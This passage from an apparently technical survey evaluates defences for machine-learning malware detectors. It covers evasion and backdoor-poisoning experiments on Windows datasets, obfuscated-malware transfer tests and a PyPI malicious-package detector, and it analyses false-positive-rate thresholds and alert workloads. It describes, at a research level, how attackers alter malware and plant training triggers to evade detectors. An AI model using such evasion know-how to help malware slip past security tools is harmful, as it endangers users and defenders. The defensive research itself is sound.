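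The thesis reports these attacked detection rates without an FPR. It defines robustness as accuracy on altered files, and its accuracy figures for EMBER cannot come from a strict threshold. The ordinary single network has an accuracy of 94.11% on EMBER, but at any FPR of 1% or less it detects at most 84.32% of the malware. On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and benign files, that would limit its accuracy to (84.32 + 100) / 2, or about 92.2%. The reported accuracy must therefore come from a threshold with an FPR above 1%, probably the score of 0.5 that the proof uses. If the attacked rates come from that threshold too, they don't show how well the defence would work at an FPR of 0.1%. SOREL-20M has 2.8 million benign test files, which would have been enough to measure this.

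### Tests on real altered malware

Doan and colleagues also ran two tests on real programs. In the first, they added a section of 100,000 identical bytes to each of 7,137 malicious files. In the second, they used 1,001 files that another team had altered with a stronger attack and released in 2021.

| Detector | Padded files detected | Files from the other team detected |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 92.5% | 11.2% |
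| Single network | 69.5% | 74.9% |
| Bayesian network | 72.5% | 83.1% |
| Single network, adversarially trained | 92.6% | 91.8% |
| Bayesian network, adversarially trained | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement. On the padded files, it adds 23 percentage points to the single network, while the Bayesian method without it adds three. This fits with *Attacking Bayes* (2024), a later study of Bayesian networks in general, which used fairly simple attacks to test the claim that such networks are inherently robust and found that they are not.

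The 99.9% is surprisingly high, since the same kind of detector caught only 95.5% of the unaltered malware in SOREL-20M's test set and 89.2% in EMBER's. These files may have been easy to detect even before they were altered, or the detector may treat a large block of padding as suspicious in itself. In the second case, it might also flag harmless programs with padding, which a test on such programs would show. Neither attack was adapted to the defended networks, so an attacker who could query them would probably do better.

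### Filling sparse regions

*Density Boosts Everything* (Tian, Kong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that many features have almost the same value in nearly every file. One EMBER feature, for example, counts references to the Windows registry, and very few files have high counts. A network can give such rare values a large weight without increasing its training error much, because so few training files have them. The detectors were very likely to call a file benign if it had more than 1,607 registry references, and an attacker can easily add more references to a file.

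Their first remedy is to compress the features so that rare values become less rare:

1. They pull extreme values in to a limit, which is three times the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles beyond those percentiles. If the two percentiles are equal, the most common value becomes 0 and all others become 1.
2. They sort each feature's values into 100 bins and merge neighbouring bins until each holds at least 8% of the files or only two bins are left.
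3. If a feature still has a value below 8%, they bundle it with a rare value of another feature, choosing a pair that seldom occurs in the same file.

In the paper's example of the third step, the rare value of one feature occurs in 5% of files and the rarest value of another occurs in 9%. Bundling them gives a combined value that covers 14% of files. On EMBER, bundling reduces 2,381 features to 1,239. An earlier version of the method discarded 73% of the sparse features, which lost useful information.

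The second remedy, density boosting, changes the training. For each training file, the software makes a copy, picks between 1% and 15% of the features at random and gives them new values, with rare values the most likely. If a feature's value i occurs in a share dᵢ of the files, its probability of being the new value is

(1/dᵢ) / Σₖ(1/dₖ).

For three values with shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, the probabilities are about 9%, 30% and 61%. The copy keeps the original's label, so rare values appear in both harmless and malicious files and the network learns not to rely on them.

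The largest improvement was against backdoor attacks, which differ from evasion in that the attacker tampers with the training data. The attacker adds harmless files containing a distinctive pattern, the trigger, so that the detector learns to treat it as a sign of a benign file and lets through malware that contains it. With 3,000 planted files (1% of the benign training set) and a trigger of 16 rare feature values, the attack succeeded on 99.99% of malware against an ordinary network. Compression reduced this to 29.14%, and density boosting to 23.71%. Success rose to 50% when the attacker planted ten times as many files, and above 93% with a trigger of 128 features, which would be hard to build into a real program.

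### How a high F1 score can hide a high false-positive rate

On EMBER's 2017 files, the F1 score rose from 99.302% for the ordinary network to 99.488% with both remedies. Tian and colleagues report that the defended network misses 0.642% of the malware and has an FPR of 0.381%, almost four times Nguyen and colleagues' limit of 0.1% for production systems.

With equal numbers of malicious and benign files, a detection rate of D and an FPR of F, the F1 score is

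F1 = 2D / (1 + D + F).

For the defended network this is 2 × 0.99358 / (1 + 0.99358 + 0.00381), or 99.488%. But many other detectors would have the same score. The table shows three detectors with this score, of which only the middle one is real, and what each would do on a stream of one million files of which 100 are malicious.

| Detection rate | FPR | F1, equal classes | False alarms in the stream | Share of alarms that are real |
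|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.98% | 0% | 99.488% | 0 | 100% |
| 99.36% | 0.381% | 99.488% | 3,810 | 2.5% |
| 100% | 1.03% | 99.488% | 10,292 | 1.0% |

An F1 score of exactly 99% would allow an FPR of 2.0%. The score weights a false alarm and a missed malicious file equally, which makes some sense when the classes are the same size but very little when only one file in 10,000 is malicious.

The same weighting affects the ranking of the detectors. The defended network has a higher F1 score than LightGBM, which scores 99.470%. LightGBM misses more malware (0.799%) but has the lowest FPR of all the models (0.258%). For every six million files scanned on the stream in the table, the defended network would catch one more malicious file and raise about 7,400 more false alarms. Most security teams would choose LightGBM at these thresholds.

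Some of density boosting's higher F1 score may come from a more lenient operating point. Compression alone gave 363 false alarms and 721 missed files. Adding density boosting reduced the missed files to 642 but raised the false alarms to 381. The increase in false alarms is small enough to be chance, but a slightly lower threshold would also have reduced missed files and raised false alarms.

Raising each model's threshold until its FPR was 0.1% and comparing detection rates could settle these questions. EMBER's test set is just large enough for this. We cannot calculate how much detection each model would lose from the raised threshold using only its errors at a single threshold.

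Tian and colleagues' score for performance over time has the same limitation. They measured F1 in each of 16 months of SOREL-20M files, starting in January 2018, and took the area under the curve as an average. This average rose from 92.85% to 95.14%, compared with 94.65% for LightGBM. On balanced data, an F1 of 95.14% could come with an FPR of up to 10%. The months are not balanced, so the true limit differs. The average also does not show whether the improvement came from fewer false alarms or fewer missed files.

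### Evasion and the files that a detector rejects

The two remedies helped much less against evasion than against backdoors. Tian and colleagues attacked each detector with 1,000 real malicious programs, each flagged by at least 40 antivirus products. One attack, GAMMA, adds content from harmless programs and may query the detector up to 100 times. It succeeded on 86.9% of files against the fully defended network, but on only 61.8% against a version that kept density boosting and discarded sparse features instead of bundling them. Bundling preserves the sparse features' influence on the verdict, which helps detection when there is no attack but also helps the attacker. The version that discarded them had a lower F1 score, 99.322%.

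The second attack, MAB-malware, tries several kinds of edit and learns which ones work. With 60 queries per file, it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the models. The defence mainly slowed it down. After attacking only 100 files, it had an average success rate of 37% against the defended network and 100% against the ordinary one, although individual results for the defended network ranged from 9% to 86%.

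Tian and colleagues then added an existing defence called PAD, which combines adversarial training with a second model to reject files that look altered. Attack success rates fell to 25.6% for GAMMA and 80.6% for MAB-malware. Most of the protection against GAMMA came from the second model, since without it GAMMA still succeeded 68.5% of the time.

The combined detector rejected 3.05% of files and had an F1 score of 99.362%. Whether a rejection counts as a false alarm depends on what happens to the file next, but if a harmless program is blocked, the effect on the user is much the same. If the 3.05% refers to EMBER's 200,000 test files, the detector rejected 6,100 of them. An FPR of 0.1% allows 100 false alarms on the 100,000 benign files, so the rejections alone would exceed that limit if 2% of the rejected files were harmless.

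## Training on obfuscated malware and testing on other datasets

Malware authors often obfuscate their programs by rewriting or wrapping the code so that it is harder to recognise but does the same thing. A defender can collect such files and train on them, which takes far less computing than generating attacks against a particular detector. In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) trained detectors with and without a set of obfuscated files, then tested them on data from other sources.

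### Six datasets in one format

One training set combined EMBER 2018 with BODMAS. The other also included ERMDS, a 2022 collection whose creators obfuscated programs in three ways: in the source code, in the finished program file, and by packing. The detectors never trained on TRITIUM, INFERNO or SOREL-20M.

| Dataset | Malicious | Benign | Period | False alarms at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
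| BODMAS | 57,293 | 77,142 | August 2019 to September 2020 | 77 |
| ERMDS | 76,662 | 30,229 | 2022 | 30 |
| TRITIUM | 19,712 | 17,785 | 2022 | 18 |
| INFERNO | 1,432 | 1,432 | not given | 1 |
| SOREL-20M, test files | 1,360,622 | 2,834,441 | January to April 2019 | 2,834 |

For *BODMAS*, Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues (2021) sampled malware every month from a security company's database and sorted it into 581 families. The period in the table covers only the malware. The benign files go back to 2007, so a detector trained on BODMAS could partly learn to tell old programs from new ones.

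The TRITIUM and INFERNO datasets come from *Rapidrift* (Manikandaraja, Aaby and Pitropakis, 2023). TRITIUM's malware comes from MalwareBazaar, a public source of malware samples. INFERNO's comes from tools such as Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, which both security testers and criminals use to build programs that get past antivirus software. *Rapidrift* does not report where the benign files in either dataset came from, although those files determine the threshold.

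Vieira and colleagues almost certainly swapped the malicious and benign counts for ERMDS when they listed 30,229 files as malicious. They report an F1 score of 83.7% and an AUC of 55.0% for one detector on ERMDS. If only 28% of the files were malicious, an F1 score that high would require an AUC above 70%. *Efficient Malware Detection with Optimized Learning on High-Dimensional Features* (Choudhary, Pawar and Haribhakta, 2025) lists most ERMDS files as malicious.

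All six datasets describe a file by the same 2,381 EMBER features, so a detector trained on one can score files from another. The feature values also depend on the version of the parsing software. The data page *BODMAS Malware Dataset* names the version and says EMBER used the same one. Vieira and colleagues don't say which versions produced the features in the other datasets.

They adapted their method from Choudhary and colleagues:

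1. Scale each feature by its median and spread in the training data, then to a range from 0 to 1.
2. Reduce the 2,381 features to 128, 256 or 384. One way is to let XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees, rank the features by how much they help it classify the training files, and to keep the best. The other is principal component analysis (PCA), which combines features into new ones that preserve as much variation as possible and ignores the labels.
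3. Split the training files into two halves and train a separately tuned model of the same type on each.
4. Average the two models' scores, with the weights that worked best on validation data.

Four types of tree model, two ways of reducing the features and three sizes gave 24 pairs of models for each training set.

### Detection on familiar files

Among the models trained without ERMDS, LightGBM with 384 selected features performed best. On test files from EMBER and BODMAS, it detected 97.50% of the malware at an FPR of 1% and 91.25% at 0.1%. The best PCA version with 384 features had an F1 score only one point lower, but it detected 84.0% of the malware at an FPR of 0.1%, about seven points less.

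When the training data included ERMDS, the LightGBM pair had detection rates of 96.90% and 89.61%. Vieira and colleagues attribute the small decline to the variety of the obfuscated files, which spreads out the features of files in the same class and narrows the separation between malicious and benign files.

This is plausible, because harmless software often looks obfuscated too. Among the 200,000 Windows programs used in *ViPER* (2026), a scanning tool marked 76% of the malware and 73% of the benign files as packed, though it also counted installers as packed. A detector that learns to treat packing as suspicious will give many harmless programs higher scores, so the threshold has to go up.

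But the experiment doesn't test the explanation. Vieira and colleagues did not measure the spread or the separation, and they changed both the training set and the test set, which now included ERMDS files. Suppose those files made up roughly 11% of the test malware, as in Choudhary and colleagues' version. If the detector caught 77% of them and still caught 91.25% of the other malware, the overall detection rate would be 89.6%, so the harder test could account for the whole decline.

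### Detection on the other datasets

Vieira and colleagues list the LightGBM pair's results on each external dataset. They also list the best of the 24 pairs wherever it beat the LightGBM pair. All used 384 features except the random forest and the PCA version, which used 128.

| Test data | Model | ERMDS in training | Detection at 1% FPR | Detection at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRITIUM | LightGBM | no | 96.3% | 81.1% |
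| TRITIUM | LightGBM | yes | 96.0% | 77.5% |
| TRITIUM | XGBoost | yes | 97.1% | 65.9% |
| INFERNO | LightGBM | no | 86.5% | 81.9% |
| INFERNO | LightGBM | yes | 86.2% | 45.2% |
| INFERNO | Random forest | no | 84.7% | 46.4% |
| INFERNO | XGBoost | yes | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| SOREL-20M | LightGBM | no | 35.5% | 14.8% |
| SOREL-20M | LightGBM | yes | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| SOREL-20M | Extra Trees | no | 54.6% | 30.1% |
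| SOREL-20M | XGBoost with PCA | yes | 25.4% | 9.4% |
| ERMDS | LightGBM | no | 9.4% | 3.0% |

Adding ERMDS to the training data sharply lowered detection on SOREL-20M. At an FPR of 0.1%, the LightGBM pair trained without ERMDS would catch about 201,000 malicious files with 2,834 false alarms. The pair trained with it would catch about 2,600, fewer than the number of false alarms. Detection falls from 30.1% for the best pair trained without ERMDS to 9.4% for the best pair trained with it.

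The large swings on INFERNO are much weaker evidence because one benign file sets the threshold there. A single harmless program with a high score could explain why LightGBM drops from 81.9% to 45.2%. At an FPR of 1%, which allows 14 false alarms, the two versions differ by at most half a point. The difference on TRITIUM at 0.1% depends on 18 benign files and could also be due to chance.

The "best" pairs appear to be those with the highest F1 score, which is a poor guide to performance at a strict threshold. On INFERNO, the random forest has a higher F1 score than LightGBM (94.5% against 92.3%) but detects far less malware at an FPR of 0.1%. On ERMDS, LightGBM's F1 score of 83.7% is only 0.2 percentage points higher than the score from flagging every file.

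Training on obfuscated files appears to have greatly improved detection of similar files. Vieira and colleagues did not test the ERMDS-trained detectors on ERMDS alone, but the mixed test allows an estimate. With the composition assumed above, a detector could reach the 96.90% detection rate at an FPR of 1% only by catching at least about 70% of the ERMDS malware, compared with 9.4% for the detector that had never seen any. The two thresholds differ, however, because the 1% applies to all benign files in the mixed test, and the FPR on the benign ERMDS files may have been higher.

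Manikandaraja and colleagues showed the same effect on a much smaller scale. A detector trained on BODMAS, which contains no GuLoader files, missed 486 of those in TRITIUM. After they added ten GuLoader files to its training data, it missed none. With some other random selections of GuLoader files, it took more than ten. About a quarter of the tested files had fingerprints similar to those of the training files, so part of the improvement came from recognizing near-copies.

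### Why SOREL-20M was so difficult

Vieira and colleagues attribute the poor results on SOREL-20M to changes in time and source, but time can't explain much. Most of the training data come from EMBER, whose files go up to 2018, and the SOREL-20M test files start on 12 January 2019. BODMAS and ERMDS are newer than SOREL-20M, so the training data include files from both before and after it. TRITIUM is about four years newer than most of the training data, yet the detector trained without ERMDS still caught 81.1% of the malware in TRITIUM.

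SOREL-20M is also hard for LightGBM in general. By the estimate given earlier, Harang and Rudd's LightGBM models, which were trained on SOREL-20M, would detect about 49% of malware at an FPR of exactly 0.1%. So about 42 points of the 76-point fall from 91.25% to 14.8% might remain even if the model were trained on SOREL-20M. This split is rough because the models have different settings and numbers of features.

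The rest is probably due to where the files and labels came from. Sophos did not label files by counting antivirus verdicts, and its collection may include doubtful files that EMBER excludes. The benign files, which determine the threshold, also differ.

None of this explains why adding ERMDS made the results worse, because the SOREL-20M test files were the same both times. Besides obfuscation, ERMDS added files from 2022, benign programs from another source, and more than twice as many malicious files as benign ones. A detector can exploit such differences by learning which collection a file resembles. This may have been a problem in Choudhary and colleagues' version, which used 57,286 BODMAS files, almost exactly the number of malicious files in BODMAS. They seem to have left out its benign files, so any sign that a file came from BODMAS would also have been a sign of malware.

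XGBoost also ranked the features separately for each training set, so the two LightGBM pairs probably used different features. PCA had done worse on nearly every familiar test, but it produced the best ERMDS-trained detector on SOREL-20M, which hints that features chosen to suit ERMDS transfer badly. An experiment could isolate the effect of obfuscation by keeping the features fixed and training two detectors, one with a set of programs added in their original form and the other with the same programs added in obfuscated form.

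Yang and colleagues report a result consistent with the SOREL-20M result, with similar weaknesses. They tested four detectors, all trained on older data, on BODMAS. The detector trained on a collection of mostly packed malware from the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) did worst. Its F1 score fell to 47% in August 2020, which corresponds to a detection rate of about 31%. The UCSB collection was also the smallest of the three used for training.

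A larger training set does not guarantee better detection on other datasets. Manikandaraja and colleagues tested three detectors on 7,241 TRITIUM files from families absent from BODMAS. At an FPR of 0.1%, their counts imply that the detector trained on EMBER detected 83% of these files, compared with 69% for the one trained on the far larger SOREL-20M and 67% for the one trained on BODMAS, the most recent of the three datasets.

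### Resetting the threshold for every dataset

Vieira and colleagues report detection rates at FPRs of 1% and 0.1% for every dataset, but never a realised FPR. They must therefore have read each detection rate off that dataset's own ROC curve, which resets the threshold for each dataset. Manikandaraja and colleagues evidently did the same, since all three of their detectors raise seven false alarms on the 7,000 benign files paired with the new families, an FPR of 0.1%.

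An antivirus company has no labels for its customers' files, so it would keep the threshold from its validation data, and the FPR would change along with the detection rate. The published figures, including the 14.8% on SOREL-20M, are compatible with two outcomes. If the SOREL-20M malware gets lower scores than the malware in EMBER, users would see few false alarms and a lot of missed malware. If the benign files get higher scores, users might see good detection but many false alarms.

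Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold for an FPR of 0.1% on validation data from that detector's own collection, then kept the threshold when they measured the FPR on 12 months of BODMAS data.

| Detector | Training data | Lowest and highest monthly FPR | Months above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | EMBER | 0.00% and 0.18% | 1 |
| Decision trees | UCSB, mostly packed malware | 0.01% and 0.33% | 2 |
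| Decision trees | SOREL-20M | 0.05% and 4.82% | 7 |
| Neural network | SOREL-20M | 0.10% and 6.68% | 11 |

They write that most detectors stayed within the target false-positive rate except in occasional months, but the neural network exceeded it in all but one. A month has only about 5,000 benign files, so small overruns could be chance, but the peaks are too large to be. In February 2020, the neural network raised about 247 false alarms, compared with four at the target rate. The EMBER detector raised about three that month, although the two had nearly the same F1 score (93.2% and 93.4%). All four detectors had their two worst months in January and February 2020, which suggests that the benign files changed.

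Choudhary and colleagues' results show how much the FPR can differ between datasets. Their precision and detection rates imply an FPR of 2.9% on familiar files, 0.5% on TRITIUM and 8.4% on INFERNO. They don't state the threshold, but they probably used the same one throughout. If so, the FPR at that threshold was about 18 times as high on INFERNO as on TRITIUM.

A company can reset its threshold fairly if it first labels some recent files. Manikandaraja and colleagues tried this on BODMAS, using each month's files to set the threshold for the next month. When they aimed for an FPR of 0.1%, they averaged six false alarms and 305 missed malicious files a month, or an FPR of about 0.12% and a detection rate of 93%. They preferred the threshold that maximised the detection rate minus the FPR, which cut the missed files to 34 but raised the false alarms to 29. This rule gives one percentage point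 of FPR the same weight as one point of detection, and the resulting FPR of about 0.6% is too high for the production systems that Nguyen and colleagues describe.

### Obfuscation without a target

Like the files in EMBER2024's challenge set, the ERMDS and INFERNO files were not made to evade the specific detectors tested. The results are therefore clean detection rates, even though some of the files came from tools built for evasion. Lucas and colleagues, by contrast, optimised their attacks against MalConv itself.

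A low detection rate on untargeted obfuscation is bad for the defender, because an attacker could evade the detector without studying it. A high rate is little evidence of how the detector would perform against a targeted attack. The XGBoost pair's 97.1% on TRITIUM shows only that it recognises most of that malware in the form its authors released.

The 3.0% on ERMDS also can't be converted into an attack success rate, because that would require scoring each program before and after obfuscation at the same threshold. Vieira and colleagues scored the ERMDS files only as supplied. Some of those programs might have escaped detection even without obfuscation, and the threshold came from ERMDS's own benign files, which may have had unusually high scores.

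## Malicious software packages: one detector, different alarm budgets

Anyone can publish a package on PyPI, the public repository of Python software, and installing a package can run its code immediately. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) built a detector for malicious packages. They tested it in the laboratory on malicious packages altered specifically to evade it, and also on packages uploaded to PyPI over several months. The PyPI test shows how much of a laboratory gain carries over to real traffic.

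### What the detector reads

The detector converts a package's source code into 384 numbers without running the code. Of these, 215 are counts of calls to security-related functions, such as those that open a network connection or run a system command. Five are counts of suspicious sequences, such as collecting details about the computer and then contacting the network. Others are counts of signs of obfuscation or measures of how random the text in the code looks.

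Montaruli and colleagues trained a single decision tree, a random forest (which combines many trees), and an XGBoost model on these features. They compared the models with GuardDog, which uses hand-written rules. The data came from MalwareBench, a 2023 collection of 3,190 malicious and 3,368 benign Python packages. They used five-fold cross-validation and averaged the results.

Their software produced the altered packages through a problem-space attack, rewriting malicious code without changing its behaviour. It can encode text such as web addresses, rename functions, write a function call in an unusual but equivalent form, or add code that does nothing. An optimiser tried different changes and scored each result with the detector, looking for the lowest score.

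For adversarial training, they added altered packages to the training data and retrained XGBoost. They then altered the test packages again, this time against the retrained model. The training data had included the same kinds of change, but not these packages.

| Detector | Detection of ordinary packages, 1% FPR | Detection of altered packages, 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | 6.63% | 1.00% |
| Decision tree | 69.14% | 4.60% |
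| Random forest | 90.54% | 12.10% |
| XGBoost | 95.27% | 24.30% |
| XGBoost, adversarially trained | 95.64% | 86.81% |

Assuming that packages the detector missed before the attack stay missed, adversarial training cut the attack success rate against XGBoost from 74% to 9%. Detection of unmodified malicious packages rose by 0.37 percentage points, or about 12 packages, which could be due to chance. When Lucas and colleagues trained the Windows raw-byte detectors this way, the detectors mostly detected somewhat less unmodified malware.

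The choice of training packages may explain part of the difference. Montaruli and colleagues trained on only the 20% of altered packages that the original model still scored as most malicious. Learning to flag those should raise the scores of few benign packages. The threshold was also more lenient. Each of the five test sets had about 674 benign packages, so an FPR of 1% means about seven false alarms. At 0.1% there would be less than one, so this experiment can't measure how much adversarial training degrades performance at a strict threshold.

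### Eighty days of live packages

The researchers collected new releases from PyPI for 80 days from 2 October 2024, leaving out packages without source code. This gave 122,398 releases of 48,712 packages. They took labels from two databases of known malicious packages and checked by hand whatever the detectors flagged. Of the releases, 354 were malicious, about 1 in 350.

| Live results at 1% FPR | XGBoost | XGBoost, adversarially trained |
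|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1,210 | 1,210 |
| Malicious packages found | 242 | 246 |
| Detection rate | 68.4% | 69.5% |
| Alerts a day | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 16.7% | 16.9% |

Adversarial training raised detection by about one percentage point. Both models found the same 234 packages. The adversarially trained model found another 12, and the other model found a different 8. That difference could easily be due to chance.

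Even this small gain is probably overstated. The researchers tried ten mixes, with between 10% and 100% of the altered packages in the training data, and chose the 20% mix because it did best on these same live releases. Models trained on the other nine mixes all detected fewer malicious packages than the model without adversarial training. With all the altered packages included, the detection rate was 41%.

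A second live period gives a fairer comparison because it came after the data used to choose the mix. It began on 31 March 2025, lasted 37 days and contained 216 malicious releases.

| Training data | Detection without adversarial training | Detection with it |
|---|---|---|
| MalwareBench | 68.1% | 70.8% |
| MalwareBench and first live period | 77.3% | 83.3% |

The FPR was about 0.86% in all four cases, so a more lenient threshold does not explain the improvements. Adversarial training increased detections by 6 packages with the original training data and by 13 with the larger set. Adding recent live packages helped more, increasing detections by 20 even without adversarial training.

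These gains are less certain than they look, because attackers often upload many packages with nearly the same code within a few days, as part of one campaign. Of 92 packages the researchers examined that the final detector found at a stricter threshold, 87 belonged to 22 such campaigns. The 13 extra packages could come from one or two campaigns.

The labels also favour the detectors, because a malicious package that nobody noticed counts as benign and one that only these detectors found counts as a success. For the additional training data, the researchers tried to exclude unnoticed malware by taking benign packages only if they scored at least 8 on SourceRank, a measure of popularity and quality. *SourceBroken* (Montaruli, Ponta and colleagues, 2026) later studied how attackers can inflate that score, so it isn't a reliable filter.

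### Why the laboratory gain shrank

In the laboratory, adversarial training raised detection of altered packages by 62.5 percentage points. An optimiser targeting the detector had altered every malicious package in that test. In the first live period, only 66 of the 254 malicious packages that either model found (26%) showed any of the obfuscation techniques from the study, and only 31 used more than one.

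If 26% of live malware had been as hard to detect as the altered packages in the laboratory, adversarial training would have raised overall detection by about 16 points (0.26 × 62.5). The actual gain was one point, so the rarity of obfuscation explains only part of the gap.

The obfuscated packages in live traffic were also much easier to catch. Ordinary XGBoost found 59 of the 66, and the adversarially trained model found 65. The attackers had not tuned these packages against this detector, and its features count common signs of obfuscation, so crude obfuscation can raise a package's score. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), a study of the main repository for JavaScript packages, likewise found that code meant to hide an attack can reveal it.

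The 26% figure leaves out the 100 malicious packages that both models missed. Montaruli and colleagues don't report how many of those were obfuscated. If all of them were, obfuscated packages would make up 47% of the malware, and both models would have caught a far smaller share of the obfuscated packages than the figures above suggest.

The adversarially trained model detected 181 packages without obfuscation, and the ordinary model detected 183. The researchers suggest that adversarial training may make the model give too much weight to obfuscation. A difference of two packages is weak evidence for this, but the poor results of the other nine mixes suggest the risk is real.

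The effect of adding the new features followed the opposite pattern. The researchers had extended an older open-source tool with counts of function calls, suspicious sequences and obfuscation patterns. The table shows the percentage-point change in XGBoost's detection rate at a 1% FPR.

| Change to the detector | Laboratory, ordinary packages | Laboratory, altered packages | First live period |
|---|---|---|---|
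| New features | +2.3 | +10.3 | +24.3 |
| Adversarial training | +0.4 | +62.5 | +1.1 |

The new features were by far the more valuable change on live packages, though someone with only the laboratory results for ordinary packages might have dropped them as hardly worth the effort. The old features already achieved 93% detection on MalwareBench, which left little room to show an improvement.

### What live traffic can't show

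In the live trial, attackers had no reason to evade this detector, because PyPI wasn't using it to block packages. According to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, most attackers on npm, the JavaScript repository, don't attempt evasion, because npm doesn't scan packages before publication and simple attacks still work. More attackers could try to evade detection once a repository starts blocking simple attacks.

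An attacker could then upload variants and see which ones survive. They could also practise offline, since Montaruli and colleagues published their code and data. The laboratory figures of 24% and 87% are probably a better guide to that situation than the one-point live gain. But the 87% is for kinds of change used in the model's training, and a new technique might well evade the model more often.

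An earlier study found that 68.6% of malicious packages had their malicious code in setup.py, a file that runs during installation and that security tools watch closely. Among the 92 packages mentioned above, the share was 38%. Montaruli and colleagues think attackers may be moving their code to less closely watched files, though the 92 include only packages that their detector caught.

Adversarial training can be justified as a precaution even if it improves live detection only slightly. Suppose it lowers detection of ordinary malware by one percentage point and raises detection of malware altered as in the laboratory by 62.5 points. The gains and losses balance when 1.6% of malicious packages are altered that way, or 4.6% if the loss is three points. A repository that expects its attackers to adapt could reasonably accept either loss.

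### Alerts a day for PyPI's maintainers

PyPI introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms. In interviews that Montaruli and colleagues cite, maintainers had about 20 minutes a week to review alerts and needed about a minute for each. The researchers therefore proposed an FPR of 0.1% for them.

The next table uses the final detector, which was adversarially trained on both MalwareBench and the first live period. It also uses the release volume from the second live period, roughly 2,480 a day, of which about six were malicious. The last column allows one minute per alert.

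| Maximum FPR | Detection rate | False alarms a day | Malicious packages found a day | Alerts a day | Review time a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 96.3% | 743 | 5.6 | 748 | 87 hours |
| 10% | 90.7% | 247 | 5.3 | 253 | 29 hours |
| 1% | 83.3% | 21 | 4.9 | 26 | 3 hours |
| 0.1% | 42.6% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 33 minutes |
| 0.05% | 35.6% | 0.9 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 21 minutes |

Montaruli and colleagues conclude that an FPR of 0.1% fits the budget of 20 minutes a week, because the false alarms take about 15 minutes. But a maintainer has to read every alert to find out which ones are false. That takes 33 minutes a week at an FPR of 0.1%, and slightly more than 20 minutes even at 0.05%.

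The strict threshold misses a lot of malware. Raising the FPR from 0.1% to 1% would find 88 more malicious packages over the 37 days, but it would also add 700 false alarms, or eight for each package. Raising it again to 10% would find only 16 more, with over 500 additional false alarms for each. If the maintainers could spare three hours a week, 1% would look like a good choice.

They may have more time now than when they gave those interviews. PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, about 38 a week, and handled 66% of them within four hours (PyPI, 2025). At a minute each, those reports alone would take nearly twice the old budget. The amount of malware published on PyPI and then removed is also up 60% on last year, according to the Python Software Foundation's *Announcing new Security Developer at the PSF* (2026).

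The number of harmless uploads matters at least as much for the workload. The researchers collected about 1,530 releases a day in late 2024 and 2,480 in spring 2025. PyPI counted 3.9 million new files in 2025, or about 10,700 a day. The file count is higher because one release can contain several files. A scanner that judged each file separately with an FPR of 0.1% would raise almost 11 false alarms a day.

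Administrators in the same interviews called even an FPR of 0.01% unacceptably high. For the releases in the table, that FPR would produce one false alarm every four days. The study gives no detection rate at 0.01%, but the rate would be at most the 35.6% measured at 0.05%.

The Python Software Foundation plans to expand a program that automatically quarantines packages, to reduce manual work. If a classifier triggered the quarantine, a false alarm could make a harmless package unavailable until someone reviewed it. But some false alarms hardly matter. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a detector that scanned 64,348 PyPI packages over 39 days and raised 144 alerts, 31 of them false. Of the false alerts, 25 were for demos that users had uploaded as tests and six were for harmless pranks.

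Two gaps limit the usefulness of the PyPI figures. Montaruli and colleagues tested the effect of adversarial training on live packages only at an FPR of 1%, so we don't know whether it helps or hurts at the 0.1% they recommend to maintainers. They also don't say which data they used to set the thresholds. In the first live period, each of the eleven models raised between 1,210 and 1,220 false alarms, and an FPR of exactly 1% would be 1,220. Thresholds carried over from MalwareBench would almost certainly have produced more varied counts, so the researchers probably set them using the live labels. A maintainer could therefore get more or fewer alerts than the table shows.

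### Alerts a day for a company

A company needs to check only the packages it uses. Montaruli and colleagues worked with a large software company that gave them a list of 584 Python packages from some of its products. These packages had 1,596 releases over the same 37 days, about 43 a day. With so few releases to check, the company could use a much lower threshold, and the researchers chose the one that had given a detection rate of about 90% and an FPR of 10% on PyPI as a whole.

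| FPR on all PyPI releases | Realised FPR on the company's packages | False alarms in 37 days | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.1% | 130 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 2.9% | 46 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 0.13% | 2 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

At the 10% setting, the company gets fewer false alarms a day than PyPI's maintainers would at 0.1%, mostly because PyPI had 58 times as many releases. The company's packages also scored lower than the average PyPI release, so they raised only 1.2 false alarms a day instead of the 4.3 expected at an FPR of 10%.

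None of the company's packages was attacked during the trial, so all 46 alerts were false and the trial could not measure a detection rate. If malware had been as common among these releases as on PyPI overall, about four of them would have been malicious.

The 90% detection rate may not hold for the company either. An attack on one of its packages would probably add a little malicious code to a large, established program. The detector gives such programs low scores when they are harmless, and it might still do so when they contain a few malicious lines. The researchers could test this by inserting known malicious code into releases of the company's packages and counting how many the detector flags at the same threshold.

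## Robustness from month to month at three false-positive rates

Antivirus companies retrain their detectors as new malware appears, so a defence has to keep working after every update, on files that did not exist when it was designed. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li and colleagues updated a Windows malware detector every month, defended it in several ways and attacked it with altered malware from the following month. They measured the results at false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

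### A detector that adapts every month

The malware comes from MB-24+, a collection of 12,605 malicious Windows programs that MalwareBazaar published between March and December 2024. Li, Iyengar and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection*, gathered the files through September, and Li and Bertino (2025), in *LFreeDA*, added those from the last three months. Both left out June to separate the older malware from the newer. Each of the other months has 81 to 126 families, of which 27% to 50% were absent the month before. These percentages somewhat overstate how new the malware is, because a family that disappears for a month counts as new when it returns, and a new family may have only a few files.

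The collection also has 16,000 benign files. They come from clean installations of Windows 8, 10 and 11 and from common applications, and they have no dates.

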